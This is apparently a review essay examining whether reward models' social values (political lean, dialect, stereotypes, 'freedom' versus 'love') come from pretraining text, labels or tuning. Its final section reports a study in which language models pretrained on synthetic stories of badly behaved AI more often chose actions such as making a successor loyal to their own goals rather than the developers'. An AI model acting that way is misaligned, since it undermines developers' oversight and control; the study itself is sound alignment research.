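where the sum runs over all the answers to that question. The next step was to compare these shares with the shares of a group's members who chose each answer. For ordered answers, Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share that would have to move between answers by the number of places it would move. With N answers, the distance can't exceed N − 1, so

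agreement = 1 − distance / (N − 1),

averaged over the questions. Identical shares give an agreement of 1.

Suppose 50% of a group call some change good, 30% call it neither good nor bad, and 20% call it bad. The table shows how closely three imaginary reward models would agree with the group.

| Rewards for good, neither, bad | Shares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.86 |
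| 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.85 |
| 10, 0, −10 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.65 |

A reward model with no preference among the answers agrees with this group almost as well as one that ranks them in the group's own order. A model with the same ranking but larger scores does much worse. Agreement therefore depends heavily on the scale of a model's scores, which varies between reward models for reasons unrelated to opinion. This may be why Elle found that agreement depended more on the model than on the group. On PRISM, a second dataset with a different distance measure, overall agreement ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models.

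The reward models were more consistent in which groups they agreed with most and least, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and close to zero for citizens and non-citizens (0.05). The models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and relatively well with people who earned under $30,000. They agreed least with some religious groups and with people at the political extremes.

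GPT-3's filter favoured writing from educated and wealthy places, yet the reward models best fit the answers of less educated and poorer people, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the filter audits. The measure itself could explain this more simply than the writers' views failing to reach the reward model or preference labels replacing them.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 language models 25 questions from an American census survey. Many models favoured whichever answer was labelled "A". When the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the models' responses were split almost evenly on every question. The models then seemed to represent whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers, and the researchers found the same pattern in other surveys from earlier studies.

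The same thing could happen with reward models. A reward model that is indifferent among three answers has an agreement of 0.925 with a group that splits 40%, 35% and 25%, but only 0.75 with one that splits 60%, 30% and 10%, although it shares neither group's views. People at the political extremes presumably give one-sided answers to political questions, so any indifferent model would agree less with them. This would also lead seven reward models with different labels and base models to rank the groups in much the same order. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues didn't test reward models, so this remains a suspicion. Researchers could check it by calculating each group's agreement with an even split and seeing how much of Elle's ranking remains after accounting for it.

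Any ranking that passes this check could still come from the pretraining text, from instruction tuning or from the annotators. Elle's seven models differ in all three, so comparing them can't separate the causes. PRISM would help test the role of annotators because it records who gave each judgment. Researchers could train several reward models from the same base model, each on judgments from a different group. If the reward models all agreed best with the same groups, whoever supplied their labels, the annotators would be an unlikely cause.

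Elle also tried to steer the reward models toward particular groups by adding text to the prompt. Some prompts contained a short self-description, others an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and others a survey question about the group's trait with the answer filled in. The effects were small (standardized effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched a group better without steering.

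Language models that answer in words seem to adapt much more. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left on standard political tests by default but moved well to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican. Models that leaned further left by default also moved further right (a correlation of 0.80). A language model's political score therefore partly measures how it treats an unidentified questioner. Reward models might be less sensitive to who is asking, but Elle ran the tests in 2024 on models that are now old, using prompts that described the person answering rather than the person asking.

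### Stereotypes

Elle found no common pattern among the seven reward models. Some gave higher scores to sentences containing stereotypes, and others scored even sensible sentences and nonsense about the same. One might have expected reward models to favour stereotypes in general, because Caliskan and colleagues had already used word tests to find racial prejudice in the statistics of web text.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and looked closely at five strong ones. They gave the models a short context with two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The strong models tended to prefer the continuation that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but they tended to prefer the one that fit stereotypes about gender and occupation. These tendencies nearly cancelled out, so an overall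 score made the models look neutral. Across 24 models, those with better scores on RewardBench tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a rank correlation of 0.56) but, if anything, avoided gender stereotypes less (−0.37).

Web text contains stereotypes of all these kinds, so pretraining alone doesn't readily explain why reward models would reject some and accept others. Perhaps developers and annotators have paid more attention to racism and religious prejudice than to assumptions about nurses and engineers. In that case, preference labels or instruction tuning would have corrected some of the stereotypes the network learned from the web and left the rest. Researchers could test this by removing every pair that touches on race or religion from a preference dataset and retraining. If the reward model still avoided racial stereotypes, they could repeat the training on the network as it was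 before instruction tuning, to see whether the avoidance came from that step.

Such tests are sensitive to wording. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also asked reward models to choose the more acceptable of two actions. The model with the highest benchmark score was right 39% of the time with a generic prompt, which is worse than guessing, and 99.6% of the time with a prompt that made the task clear. When a model seems to prefer the wrong action, the prompt may simply not have made clear that the task was to judge right and wrong.

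### Dialect

Dialect is a cleaner test than opinion because the same content can be written in two dialects. If a reward model scores the two versions differently, it is responding to the form of the language and perhaps to the people who use it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared texts in African American English with versions in the mainstream English of white Americans. The reward models matched human preferences less often on the African American English texts, by 4% on average, and often scored them lower.

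Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, followed the problem through the stages of training. Elle measured how well nine pretrained networks from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families predicted reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English. The loss was higher for African American English in all nine, by 0.56 on average. At that difference, a network gives a typical token in the African American English version about 57% of the probability it gives one in the standard version (e^(−0.56) = 0.57).

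Elle also compared how training on each version would change the network's weights. On a scale where 1 means changes in exactly the same direction, the two versions of one problem scored 0.35, while two unrelated problems in standard English scored 0.57. A network would apparently learn less in common from one problem in two dialects than from two different problems in the same dialect. The unrelated problems came from the same benchmark, so shared phrasing may account for some of their similarity. Deleting 15% of the characters from the standard version had about the same effect as changing the dialect.

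These results are consistent with a corpus that contains relatively little African American English. Filters that delete any page containing a listed "bad word" could contribute to this scarcity, since they disproportionately remove text by and about minority groups, as Gururangan and colleagues note. But reward models don't penalise the dialect consistently, so its rarity in the corpus doesn't fully explain how they score it.

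Elle gave ten reward models the same problem in the standard and African American dialects, followed by the same correct answer, and compared the scores. Eight of the ten had a significant preference for one version, but which version scored higher depended on the subject. Averaged over the models, the standard version scored 0.43 higher on algorithm problems, while the African American version scored 0.08 higher on logic and 0.14 higher on planning. These differences were small compared with the ordinary variation in scores.

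The direction of the preference also changed with instruction tuning. Among reward models from the Allen Institute for AI, one built on the pretrained version of an 8-billion-weight Llama network favoured standard English by 0.41, while one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured African American English by 0.19. If nothing else about the training differed, instruction tuning reversed a preference that the network would otherwise have passed on. But this is a single pair, and Elle trained no models for the study, so it can't establish at which stage of training a preference arose.

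Elle also used Christian and colleagues' method to score individual tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Elle takes this as a sign that reward models can favour a dialect's words in isolation and still penalise them in context. But the words also differ in meaning: "Calculate" is an odd answer to that question in any dialect, and many of the standard tokens came from reasoning problems. A better comparison would use pairs of words with the same meaning.

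Researchers could test whether the pretraining text causes these preferences by continuing to pretrain one copy of a network on a large amount of African American English and another on the same amount of standard English, then training a reward model from each copy on the same preference pairs. They could test the annotators' role by using the same starting network and collecting labels from people who speak the dialect. Mire and colleagues suspect that unrepresentative preference data contribute to the bias, which only the second experiment would test directly.

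### Political lean

The strongest evidence that pretraining affects a reward model's social views comes from politics. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style, then scored them with three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the largest model leaned furthest. The models had different base models and different labels, so either could be responsible.

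The researchers then trained reward models without human preferences. They started with pretrained Pythia networks of three sizes, with no instruction tuning, and trained them to score true statements above false ones. The training statements came from four datasets covering science, Wikipedia entries, common misconceptions and obvious everyday knowledge. The researchers removed political content, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. Even so, in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset, the reward model gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. This lean was usually stronger in larger networks.

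The left lean most likely came from the pretrained networks, since no annotator had expressed a political preference and nobody had tuned the networks to behave like an assistant. The Pythia networks apparently represented left-leaning statements as slightly more like true ones, so training on facts raised the scores of both. Their pretraining corpus was The Pile, in which Ceron and colleagues found about two and a half times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. This imbalance may explain the lean, but nobody has tested this by training the same network on a corpus with different politics.

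A common reply is that left-leaning statements score higher because they are more often true, at least on subjects such as climate change. The higher scores would then reflect the reward model's competence, not a political value. We can check this by topic using the table, which adds together the terms of Fulay and colleagues' regressions. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher than right-leaning ones. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order of the topics are comparable.

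| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Scientific accuracy explains at most a small part of the lean. If it were the cause, the models trained on facts should have leaned furthest left on climate change, but they leaned much further left on labour unions, where most disagreements aren't about facts. On the death penalty, models trained on human preferences favoured the left-leaning side, while models trained on facts favoured the right-leaning side. If web text gave every reward model the same political outlook, the topics should come out in roughly the same order in both columns. They don't, so labels or differences between the base models must account for some of the pattern.

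Style might also cause the lean, if true statements and left-leaning statements share some surface feature, such as fewer negations. Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model that counts sequences of up to three words on the same facts. It reproduced the lean for the dataset of everyday facts but not for the other three, so style probably explains the lean only in that dataset. The political statements could also cause the lean, because GPT-3.5 wrote all of them and may have written more fluent or more typical arguments for one side.

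An easy control would be to swap the labels and train the same networks to prefer false statements. If the networks represent left-leaning statements as closer to the truth, the reward models should now lean right. If the models still lean left, the lean has a cause unrelated to truth. Using statements written by committed members of both parties would deal with the worry about GPT-3.5.

Replications on newer reward models are hard to find, but studies of language models offer some parallels. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers with the positions of German parties and found that larger models leaned further left. The Pythia networks in Fulay and colleagues' experiment all learned from the same corpus, so differences in the text can't explain the effect of size. Larger networks may pick up more of the political lean in the text.

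Studies disagree about how language models lean politically before any tuning. Fulay and colleagues cite work by Santurkar and colleagues in which pretrained models leaned right and moved left after fine-tuning. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that pretrained models already made mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though the skew was generally milder than in models tuned for conversation. Both results suggest that later training shifts models to the left.

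The training data are consistent with this. Ceron and colleagues found a stronger left skew in OLMo 2's post-training data than in its pretraining data, as they did for the newer Olmo 3. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was about 2.8 in the pretraining data, 6.3 in the preference data and almost 12 in the example answers for fine-tuning. A reward model built on an instruction-tuned network and trained on ordinary preference pairs therefore has at least three possible sources for a left lean, namely pretraining, instruction tuning and the preference pairs. Fulay and colleagues' experiment on facts excludes two of these for Pythia, but the lean of the three reward models trained on human preferences could come from any combination. To separate the sources, researchers would have to build reward models on the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of one network and train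 each on the same preference pairs, once with the political pairs and once without them.

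## Which values have been measured in reward models, and do they come from the base model?

Tests of political lean or dialect can only find the leanings that a researcher thought to test for. A reward model's vocabulary is finite, so a researcher can look for others by scoring every token in it as an answer to one question and seeing which score highest. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) applied this method, now called exhaustive token search, to ten of the best open reward models. Models built on Meta's Llama favoured different words from those built on Google's Gemma, so several of the same researchers investigated whether the base models caused the difference.

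### Every token as an answer

The question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Gemma 2 has about 256,000 possible one-token answers, and one built on Llama 3 has about 128,000. These include words and parts of words in many languages, emoji and fragments of computer code. Most of them are poor answers, so most scores were low, but a few were far above the rest.

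One developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data. The first, built on a Gemma network with 2 billion weights, gave its highest score to "LOVE", followed by "felicity". It also gave high scores to "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", the realisation that every stranger's life is as complex as one's own. The second, built on a Llama network with 3 billion weights, gave its highest score to "freedom" (3.36), narrowly ahead of "LOVE" (3.25), and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

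The lowest scores differed even more. The Gemma-based model gave them mostly to slurs and words about murder and rape, while the Llama-based model gave them mostly to scraps of code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness shaped the first list and training for helpfulness shaped the second. But both models were trained on the same preference data, so different labels can't explain the contrast, and the base models are a more likely cause. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The labels more plausibly explain this similarity, since these words may occur more often in rejected responses than in preferred ones.

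The researchers also asked for "the worst thing ever". Pleasant words had scored higher than unpleasant ones for "greatest", and this order reversed for "worst", as it should. But many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. A high score for "greatest" is therefore not enough to establish that a reward model favours what a word stands for. For "greatest", eight of the ten models separated pleasant words from one another more sharply than unpleasant ones. For "worst", the average pattern was the opposite, though only five models showed it individually.

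Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the "greatest" thing, and in seven when it asked for the "worst". Pleasant words are more common in English than unpleasant ones, which might explain the result for "greatest" but not the one for "worst". After the researchers adjusted for pleasantness, the effect appeared in five models for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect that it comes from pretraining, which teaches a network to expect common words. That is plausible, but preference pairs also contain common words far more often than rare ones, so the effect could arise in preference training too. Before the adjustment, all ten models showed the effect for "best", so it doesn't readily explain why Llama-based and Gemma-based models differ.

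Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using 1.8 million choices by 12,515 visitors to EloEverything, a website where people choose between pairs of things that have Wikipedia pages. On average, the reward models' rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.29 with the visitors' ranking and 0.55 with one another. This means that a reward model and the visitors would put two random items in the same order about 65% of the time, and two reward models would do so about 78% of the time. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first. Out of roughly 7,500 items, "Black people" came about 200th among the visitors but about 6,600th on average among the models. The visitors are volunteers and not a representative sample of humanity, but the reward models evidently share some leanings that these people lack. Similar labels or similar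 web text could be the reason.

Christian and colleagues then compared how similarly reward models ranked tokens. In their 2026 paper, they report that the base model explains 27% of the variance, without accounting for any other differences between the models. When the 2025 analysis also included how close two models were on the RewardBench leaderboard, that closeness had a coefficient of 0.69, compared with only 0.05 for a shared base model.

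The base model may matter more than the small coefficient suggests, because models ranked close together on the leaderboard usually share a base. The models ranked 2, 3 and 5 were all built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and those ranked 10, 11 and 12 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A sample of ten is too small to separate the effect of the base model from that of leaderboard rank.

### Agency, communion and moral foundations

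In 2026, Christian and colleagues tested the same ten reward models again, using 54 prompts and two dictionaries. One dictionary covered agency and communion, and the other covered the five moral foundations, from which they used only the virtue words. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes in wording, such as "in the world" instead of "ever". For each prompt, they ranked the words by score and took the median rank of each category.

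The table shows which family of reward models ranked each category higher.

| Category | Prompts asking for the best thing | Prompts asking for the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

If a reward model favours what a word stands for, the word should rank high as an answer to what the best thing is and low as an answer to what the worst thing is. Agency, communion and care follow this pattern. Authority, loyalty and sanctity don't, because Llama-based models ranked them higher for both questions. These models may give higher scores to words like "leadership" in any short answer, for example because the words are familiar or look like complete replies. The families do differ on these three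 foundations, but the results don't show that Llama-based models value authority more.

The agency and communion rows also seem to be one finding about the balance between the two. The researchers appear to have ranked the words within each dictionary, so if agency words move up, communion words have to move down.

Llama-based reward models rank agency words such as "freedom" and "achievement" higher than Gemma-based ones do, but they don't generally rank them above communion words such as "love" and "friendship". The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models. Communion words also ranked higher within the Llama-based models' top ten, with an average rank of 3.75 against 6.67 for agency words.

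Nearly everybody approves of both freedom and love, so these models differ in how they rank good things. On plainer questions of right and wrong, reward models with different base models agree much more. Ghazaryan and Dönmez described situations in which a person could follow a social norm or break it, without stating the norm. Five strong reward models, built on Llama, InternLM2 and Mistral networks, preferred the version in which the person followed the norm 88% to 95% of the time. The models' training data also differed, so the study can't separate the influence of labels from that of base models, but its results don't appear to show a contrast as large as the one between "love" and "freedom".

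Christian and colleagues describe the difference in agency and communion as medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the results follow a bell curve, a random result from the higher-ranking family would be higher than a random one from the other family about 61% to 62% of the time.

The difference is less certain than the reported p-values suggest, because it rests on only ten models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. There are 210 ways to divide ten models into groups of those sizes, so a test that reshuffled whole models between the families could not produce a p-value below 1/210, or about 0.005. Several of the reported values are below 0.001, so the tests must have treated results from different prompts as separate observations. The prompts are close paraphrases of two questions, so the low p-values mostly show that these ten models respond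 consistently. They are weaker evidence about new reward models built on Llama or Gemma.

The ten models are not very independent either. Three of the four Gemma-based ones use the 27-billion-weight network, and two of those are successive versions of one product from the company Skywork. Size probably doesn't explain the results, though. The Llama networks have 3 or 8 billion weights and the Gemma networks 2 or 27 billion, so if the preference for communion rose or fell steadily with size, the Llama-based models should have fallen between the smaller and larger Gemma-based ones.

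A further limitation is the use of one-word answers. These largely remove the effects of length and style, but reward models normally score whole replies, where "freedom" might occur in a sentence about tax or about prison. Christian and colleagues point out that their 2025 paper found similar patterns in longer answers. It searched for strings with very high or very low scores by swapping one token at a time, and the highest-scoring strings again featured love and life. However, its two- and three-token searches used a single Gemma-based model, so they couldn't test whether the contrast with Llama persists in longer answers. The researchers also expect language models trained on these rewards to show the same leanings, but they didn't train any to check.

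### The same contrast before reward training

If reward models inherit this contrast, it should already be present in the language models they start from. Christian and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B (2B and 3B give the models' sizes in billions of weights). They used the same 54 prompts but recorded each word's log-probability as the answer instead of its reward. They ranked only the 82 of the dictionary's 162 nouns that are in both models' vocabularies.

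Llama again ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma did when the question asked for the best thing, and the pattern reversed for the worst thing. The researchers tested whether the gap between agency and communion words depends on the model, and whether that dependence changes with the question. The F statistic for this interaction would be around 1 if there were no effect. It was 58.3, and 43.2 in the pretrained versions of the same two networks.

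The full result for the instruction-tuned models is F(1, 208) = 58.3. The test uses 216 median ranks, one for each combination of two models, two categories of words, two kinds of question and 27 wordings of each kind. Subtracting the 8 averages that the analysis estimates leaves 208 degrees of freedom. The large F therefore means that one Llama model and one Gemma model differ reliably across paraphrases, but it doesn't measure how much models vary within each family.

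The study's most informative result is that the contrast already appears in the pretrained versions, before either company had trained them to behave as assistants. This suggests that instruction tuning did not create the contrast, although it may have strengthened it. The interaction accounted for about 17% of the variation not explained by the other factors in the pretrained versions and 22% in the instruction-tuned ones.

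Finding the same contrast in the language models and the reward models doesn't prove that one caused the other. A reward model discards the output matrix that produces these probabilities. Also, with only two families, the language models had an even chance of differing in the same direction as the reward models even if the two contrasts were unrelated. The researchers' controlled training runs are better evidence of cause because they kept the labels fixed and changed the base model. They also include a third family, Qwen.

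### Why rare tokens spoil the comparison

Christian and colleagues also wanted to search the whole vocabulary for differences between two language models. The implicit reward seems ideal for this, because ranking every token by it should show which tokens Llama favours most compared with Gemma. If p is Gemma's probability of a token and q is Llama's, the implicit reward is log q − log p, up to a scale and a constant.

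In practice, rare tokens ruin the ranking. A language model gives most of its vocabulary tiny probabilities, and tiny probabilities can differ by enormous factors without affecting anything the model writes. The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

MWLR = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

They call this the mixture-weighted log-ratio. The table works it out for four tokens with invented probabilities.

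| Token | p (Gemma) | q (Llama) | Log-ratio | Mixture-weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| "Love" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| "Honour" | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| A scrap of code | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The raw log-ratio would rank the scrap of code first for Llama by a wide margin, although Llama would give that answer once in a hundred million attempts. After weighting, the code's score is practically zero, and "Freedom" and "Love" are at opposite ends of the ranking. Swapping the models changes the sign of every score but not its size, which reverses the ranking.

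The weighted score is no longer the reward that would turn one model into the other, because it combines how much more likely a token is under one model than the other with how likely the token is overall. In this example, "Honour" is twice as likely under Llama, a substantial difference, but it scores almost nothing because it is unlikely under both models. The measure is good at finding differences in a model's most likely answers, but it will miss a value that appears only in unlikely ones.

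To check that the mixture-weighted log-ratio could detect a known change in values, the researchers trained the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to favor authority. They paired each of ten words, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", with 36 prompts asking for the best thing, and trained the model for 50 passes over the resulting 360 examples. On nine held-out prompts, the new model always answered with one of the ten words. The researchers then compared it with the original Gemma using eight candidate measures. When the prompts were formatted as in training, four measures, including the mixture-weighted log-ratio, ranked all ten words in the top ten. With different formatting, the mixture-weighted log-ratio tied for best with a version that weights only by the new model's probability. The researchers chose the mixture-weighted version because it treats the two models symmetrically.

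The measure also stayed close to zero for the other lists in the moral foundations dictionary, so it didn't register changes that hadn't happened. But this was an easy test, because the training had instilled an unsubtle preference and the two models were otherwise identical and shared a vocabulary. Llama and Gemma differ in many ways, and the test doesn't show how well the measure would pick out a subtle difference in values from all the others.

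### "Freedom" and "Love"

When Christian and colleagues applied the measure to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 shared tokens. "Love" ranked second to last, just ahead of the marker that starts bold text. The method wasn't set up to look for agency or communion, so they suggest that the contrast between the two may be one of the largest differences between the models. That seems right for the question they used, which was about the greatest thing ever. But that question invites answers like love and freedom, and a question about what makes a good employee might expose quite different contrasts.

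The list also shows how unequal vocabularies complicate the comparison. The shared tokens make up about two thirds of Llama's vocabulary but only a third of Gemma's. Several of the tokens that Llama favours most are fragments, such as "Lib", "Wis" and "Har", which look like the beginnings of "Liberty", "Wisdom" and "Harmony". If Llama splits a word into pieces and Gemma stores it whole, Llama will seem to favour the first piece even if both models give the full word equally often. This may be why "Friend" is sixth on the list, although friendship is a typical communion value. "Freedom" and "Love" are whole tokens in both vocabularies, so the problem affects them less.

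The researchers repeated the comparison with three sizes of Gemma 2 and seven Llama 3 models, 21 pairs in all. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair, and "Love" was always one of the two lowest-scoring tokens. This is strong evidence that the contrast is not specific to two small models. However, the pairs are far from 21 independent confirmations, because they reuse the same ten models and models in the same family have a lot in common.

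Christian and colleagues also report that the gap between the two words tends to grow with model size. The table gives the scores from comparing Llama 3.2 3B with each size of Gemma.

| Gemma 2 model | "Freedom" | "Love" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.89 |
| 9 billion weights | 0.83 | −0.62 | 1.45 |
| 27 billion weights | 1.29 | −0.64 | 1.94 |

The Llama model is the same in every row, so the score for "Freedom" must rise because larger Gemma models give the word less probability. If Llama's probability for "Freedom" were 40%, Gemma's would have to fall from about 4% to 0.7% and then to 0.06%. The last drop, between the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, would change fewer than one answer in a hundred, yet it accounts for nearly all of the growth in the gap between the last two rows. The weighting doesn't prevent this, because Llama's high probability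 keeps the weight large while Gemma's probability shrinks towards zero. Larger Gemma models may just be more certain of their favourite answer, so the trend is poor evidence that inherited values get stronger with size.

### Distillation and synthetic answers

The study identifies the base model as a source of the contrast, and its title attributes the contrast to pretraining. Whether the contrast can also be attributed to web text depends on how Google and Meta made the two pretrained networks behind the F of 43.2. Neither network learned simply by predicting the next token of web pages.

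*Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on the family, explains that the versions with 2 and 9 billion weights learned by distillation. A larger language model, called the teacher, reads the same text and supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training then adjusts the smaller model, the student, to minimise

−Σ P_T(x | c) log P_S(x | c),

where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary, c is the text so far, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Suppose a web page calls freedom the greatest thing in life, but at that point the teacher gives "love" a probability of 0.6 and "freedom" 0.2. Ordinary pretraining would push the student towards "freedom", the word on the page. Distillation pushes it towards the teacher's probabilities, so the student can acquire a leaning towards "love" from a page that praises freedom.

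Llama 3.2 3B has a similar history. The Decoder's *Meta's new Llama 3.2 brings tiny models to mobile devices* reports that Meta made the small Llama 3.2 models by cutting parts out of Llama 3.1 8B. According to Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* page, which also covers the 3B model, Meta then used the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets during pretraining.

*Gemma 2* mentions a 27-billion-weight teacher for the 9-billion-weight model but leaves open whether Google had already tuned its teachers to be assistants. If it had, the students could have learned an assistant's values in what still counts as pretraining. If the teachers had learned only from web text, distillation would just add a step between the text and the student.

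The largest Gemma 2 model offers some evidence that distillation isn't the whole explanation. Google trained this 27-billion-parameter model from scratch on 13 trillion tokens, and three of the four Gemma-based reward models in the survey use it. When Christian and colleagues listed the most likely answers to the "greatest thing" question in 2025, "Love" came first for the pretrained version, so a Gemma model can evidently come to favour "Love" without a teacher model.

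In the smaller pretrained Gemma networks, however, with 2 and 9 billion weights, the 20 most likely answers are mostly ways to begin a sentence, such as "The" and "Well", and don't include "Love". In the instruction-tuned versions of all three sizes, "Love" comes first. The test on pretrained networks avoided the sentence openings by ranking only nouns from the dictionary, so these lists don't contradict its result. But they suggest that instruction tuning contributed much to making "Love" the standard answer in the smaller models.

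That tuning relied heavily on text written by other AI systems. *Gemma 2* says that a larger model generated most of the example answers, and *Llama Herd Expands*, a news article, reports that Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on synthetic data from its 405-billion-weight model. Both companies also used preference labels. Google trained a reward model on them and used it to tune Gemma, while Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.2 in several rounds that included direct preference optimization. A reward model built on either instruction-tuned network could therefore inherit a value from Google's or Meta's labellers. In a controlled experiment, that value would appear to come from the base model, even though it came from earlier preference labels. The 21 comparisons of "Freedom" and "Love" can't rule this out, because they all used instruction-tuned models.

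Google's and Meta's pretraining data also differed in ways other than the writers' values. Google used mainly English web documents, code and science articles, and filtered them to reduce unsafe content. Meta trained Llama 3.2 on text in more languages. For the original Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a late stage of pretraining that gave extra weight to high-quality data in selected domains. If these choices about which text to use and how often caused the contrast, it would reflect the text each company selected and might not reflect the values of web writers in general.

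Researchers could test the role of distillation without training new models, because the weights of these models are public. They could repeat the log-probability test on the pretrained 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and on pretrained Llama models that, like it, were trained without a teacher. If the contrast disappeared, it probably came from the teachers. If it remained, differences in the training text would become a more likely explanation, though the models' vocabularies and architectures would still differ.

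## Can a reward model's values be predicted from its corpus?

Comparing finished models such as Llama and Gemma can't show whether training text caused their different values. A stricter test is to change the text and predict how a reward model's values will change. If the values come from web text, the prediction should be correct.

Several groups have done part of this by changing the training text of language models or classifiers and measuring the result. But published experiments that change pretraining text and then test a reward model are hard to find, and Christian and colleagues describe the effects of training-data composition as underexplored.

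### Partisan news and scored sentences

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit forums divided in a similar way. They then tested the models' reactions to the 62 statements of the political compass test, which gives social and economic scores between −10 and 10.

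The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Left-leaning Reddit forums moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed that score by an average of 1.60 points, and news by 0.64. Training for longer or on more text didn't push the scores to the extremes.

These results come from language models, but Feng and colleagues also trained four of the partisan versions of RoBERTa to classify hate speech, using the same labelled examples and settings each time. This is the closest published analogue to a reward model experiment, because a reward model is also a pretrained network trained further on labels. At detecting hate speech against Black people, the two left-leaning versions averaged 89.9 out of 100 and the two right-leaning ones 88.4. For hate speech against white people,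 the left-leaning versions averaged 85.7 and the right-leaning ones 86.6.

Text can therefore affect how a network applies labels, though in this case the effect was small and somewhat unpredictable. Feng and colleagues say right-leaning models were better at detecting hate speech against men, but their figures average 85.3 for the right-leaning pair and 85.9 for the left-leaning pair. The scores also measure how well each classifier reproduced the labels, not what it would have preferred on questions the labels left open.

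Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, pretrained small language models (124 million weights) on 3.32 billion tokens from The Pile. They used an existing classifier to score each sentence for toxicity, then put one marker before acceptable sentences and another before the rest. When they prompted the trained model with the marker for acceptable text, its writing had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model trained on the same data.

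In this study, a scoring model helped prepare the corpus, and the researchers measured the toxicity of a language model's writing. Apart from the markers, both models learned from the same text, so counting insults with a dictionary would have given the same number for each corpus. Yet the toxicity of their writing differed by a factor of about 13, so raw counts can be a poor guide to what a model will write.

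### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether language models learn from such text how an AI system behaves. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on roughly 550 billion tokens. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, in which the systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

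The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the middle column but were not written to cover those in the last column.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by synthetic documents | Other situations |
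|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

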